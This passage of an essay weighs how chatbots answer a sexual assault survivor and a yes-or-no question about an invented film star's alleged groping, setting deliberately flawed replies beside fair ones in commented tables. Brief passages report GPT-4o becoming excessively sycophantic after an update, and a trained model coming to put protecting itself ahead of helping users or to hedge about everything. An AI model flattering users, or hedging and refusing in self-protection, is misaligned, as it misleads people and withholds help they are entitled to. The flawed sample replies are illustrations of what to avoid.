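| "Drinking, kissing someone and going to his flat don't make you responsible if he carries on after you say stop." | It names the things she may be blaming herself for, and it is true whatever happened that night. |
| "Many people freeze, and freezing isn't consent." | It corrects a myth without treating the freezing as proof of an assault. |
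| "Carrying on after someone says stop is seriously wrong, and in law it can be rape." | This is the part of her second question that needs no evidence. "Can be" leaves room for the country's law and for what Colin understood. |
| "I can't tell you whether he's guilty of that, because I only have this conversation to go on, and I'd say the same to anyone who asked." | It states the limit and the reason for it. The last clause tells her that the limit isn't a judgement on her. |
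| "You don't have to prove anything to me, or decide what to call it, to get help." | The help doesn't depend on a verdict, and neither does her right to ask for it. |
| "Some medicines and tests only work within a few days, so please contact a doctor or a sexual assault service today if you can." | She is writing two days later. Drugs that prevent HIV, for instance, have to be started within 72 hours. |
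| "You don't need to tell me more about that night, and this chat may not stay private if there's an investigation." | It protects her memory and her evidence, and it warns her before she types any details. |
| "Do you feel safe at the moment, and which country are you in?" | It checks for danger and lets the chatbot find a local service. If she lived with Colin, it should also ask whether he can see her phone. |

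Ten sentences may be too many for someone in shock. The medical advice can't wait, but the sentence about freezing could go in the next message.

### "Did he do it? Yes or no."

Gareth Pym is an invented film star. A newspaper has published an interview in which a former assistant says that he groped her on a film set in 2019. Two of her friends told the paper that she told them about it that week. Pym says that he never touched her and wasn't on set that day. Police haven't said whether they are investigating. A user asks a chatbot with web search whether he did it, and wants a yes or no answer.

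An overcorrecting reply:

| Reply | Comment |
|---|---|
| "Yes, almost certainly." | Nobody has tested either account, and the chatbot has read one article. |
| "Women have nothing to gain from accusing famous men." | This is a claim about women in general. It would apply equally to a false accusation. |
| "His denial is exactly what you'd expect from an abuser." | An innocent man would deny it too. On this reasoning, nothing Pym said could count in his favour. |
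| "People are right to boycott his films." | The user didn't ask about a punishment, and the chatbot has no finding to base one on. |

An undercorrecting reply:

| Reply | Comment |
|---|---|
| "No, there's no evidence that he did." | Her account is evidence, and so is what her friends remember. |
| "He hasn't been charged, and he's innocent until proven guilty." | Both statements are true, but as a reply to this question they imply that her word counts for very little, for the reason Bolinger gives. |
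| "She waited seven years and spoke out just before his new film opened." | Even if both facts are right, putting them together hints at a motive nobody has shown. Anthropic treats misleading hints made from true statements as deception. |
| "Celebrities are easy targets for this sort of thing." | It is a claim about a base rate with no figure behind it. |

A fair reply:

| Reply | Comment |
|---|---|
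| "I don't know, so I can't give you an honest yes or no." | It answers the question first and doesn't pretend that the user asked something else. |
| "A former assistant says he groped her on a film set in 2019, and he says he never touched her." | Both people get the same verb, and the reply names the alleged act. |
| "Two of her friends say she told them about it that week, which supports her account." | It says which way the evidence points. Leaving this out for the sake of balance would favour Pym. |
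| "He says he wasn't on set that day, and the shooting schedule could show whether that's right." | His side gets the same treatment, and the user learns what to look for next. |
| "I've found no court or official inquiry that has examined the accusation, and police haven't said whether they're investigating." | It gives the legal position without implying that silence from the police clears him. |
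| "That was the position on 5 December 2026." | The sentence stays true if police charge him the next day. |

### Is the fair reply cold, evasive or partisan?

Ruth may find the chatbot's reply cold because it never says "I believe you", a phrase the World Health Organization's advice to health workers would encourage. If she asks whether it believes her, it could answer, "I'm taking what you've told me seriously, and most people who report this are telling the truth. I can't confirm what happened, but you don't need me to confirm it to get help." That answer will still hurt some survivors. No published study appears to have asked survivors to compare replies like these, so nobody knows how many would be hurt, or how much that would matter to them compared with the rest of the message.

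It would be fair to call the model evasive if it said "I don't know" regardless of the evidence. It should stop saying that once a court convicts Pym or he admits what he did. The user may still press for an opinion, and a model that estimates a 70% chance of guilt can't honestly say it has no idea. It can say it won't publish a guess about a real person based on one article. Many users will dislike that answer, but it tells them what the model is withholding and why.

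Supporters of each side may also suspect the chatbot of favouring the other. Colin's friends could object that it has accepted Ruth's story, since it sends her to a sexual assault service. But those services see people before anyone has decided what happened, and the chatbot would tell Colin just as plainly that ignoring a "stop" is wrong. Ruth's friends could rightly object that declining to call Colin a rapist helps him if he is one. The chatbot still declines because people who can hear both of them may yet decide what happened. Swap tests would show whether a model answers "I can't tell you" as readily when the accused is a woman.

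### Do instructions or training help?

No published study appears to have tested whether an instruction, a prompt or a training method makes a model less likely to blame complainants or to treat accusations as proved. On related problems, Belem and colleagues' instruction to preserve certainty only partly worked, and changing what the AI judges rewarded in the Meta study made only a small difference to sycophancy.

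A published rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Two months later, an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which *SpecEval* (2025) cites as an example of the gap between developers' rules and their models' behaviour. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the October 2026 version and that it is exploring new training methods, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

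Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules, but it makes an exception where mistakes are costly, where a model's judgement may not be reliable, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Declaring a named person guilty on one party's word meets all three conditions. A developer could therefore test an instruction like this:

> When a user describes being harmed, answer questions about blame based on what they describe, and offer help without asking for proof. Don't say a named person did it unless a court or official body has found that they did, or they have admitted it. Otherwise, report what each person says. Give both parties the same assessment of the evidence.

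The instruction could have side effects. Anthropic believes that training a narrow habit often changes a model more broadly. Its example is a model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the user, and comes to put protecting itself ahead of helping them. A model that learns never to call anyone guilty might similarly start to hedge about everything, including whether Ruth was to blame. A trial should therefore compare replies with and without the instruction and count both kinds of error, along with refusals, because the model might stop calling Colin a rapist but also stop telling Ruth that it wasn't her fault.
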